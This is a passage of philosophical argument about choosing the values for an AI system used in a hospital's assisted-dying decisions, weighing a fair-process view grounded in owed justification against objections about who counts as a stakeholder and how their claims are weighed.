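Their view depends on the moral claim that the people affected by an AI system are owed a justification. This is a much smaller commitment than either camp's view of assisted dying, and members of both camps can accept it without thinking any better of the other's view. The claim also gives a member of camp 1 specific grounds to object if the hospital keeps whatever its supplier's model already did, because the supplier's convenience doesn't justify that choice to her.

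Kevin Baum and Slavkovik apply their objection to this view too. Before a fair process can produce principles, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how to weigh what each one says. Gabriel and Keeling's premise gives standing to everyone the system affects, which helps with the first decision but does little to settle the second. Supporters of a random draw, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could each say that their rule treats the camps' claims fairly.

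The premise also isn't acceptable to everyone. Someone who thinks people with wicked aims are owed no justification would reject it, as would someone who thinks only religious authorities may settle such questions. A defender can reply that these critics' alternatives take sides much more openly, because they give one group authority over the rest. That is a good reason to prefer a fair process, but it relies on the equal standing that the critics deny.
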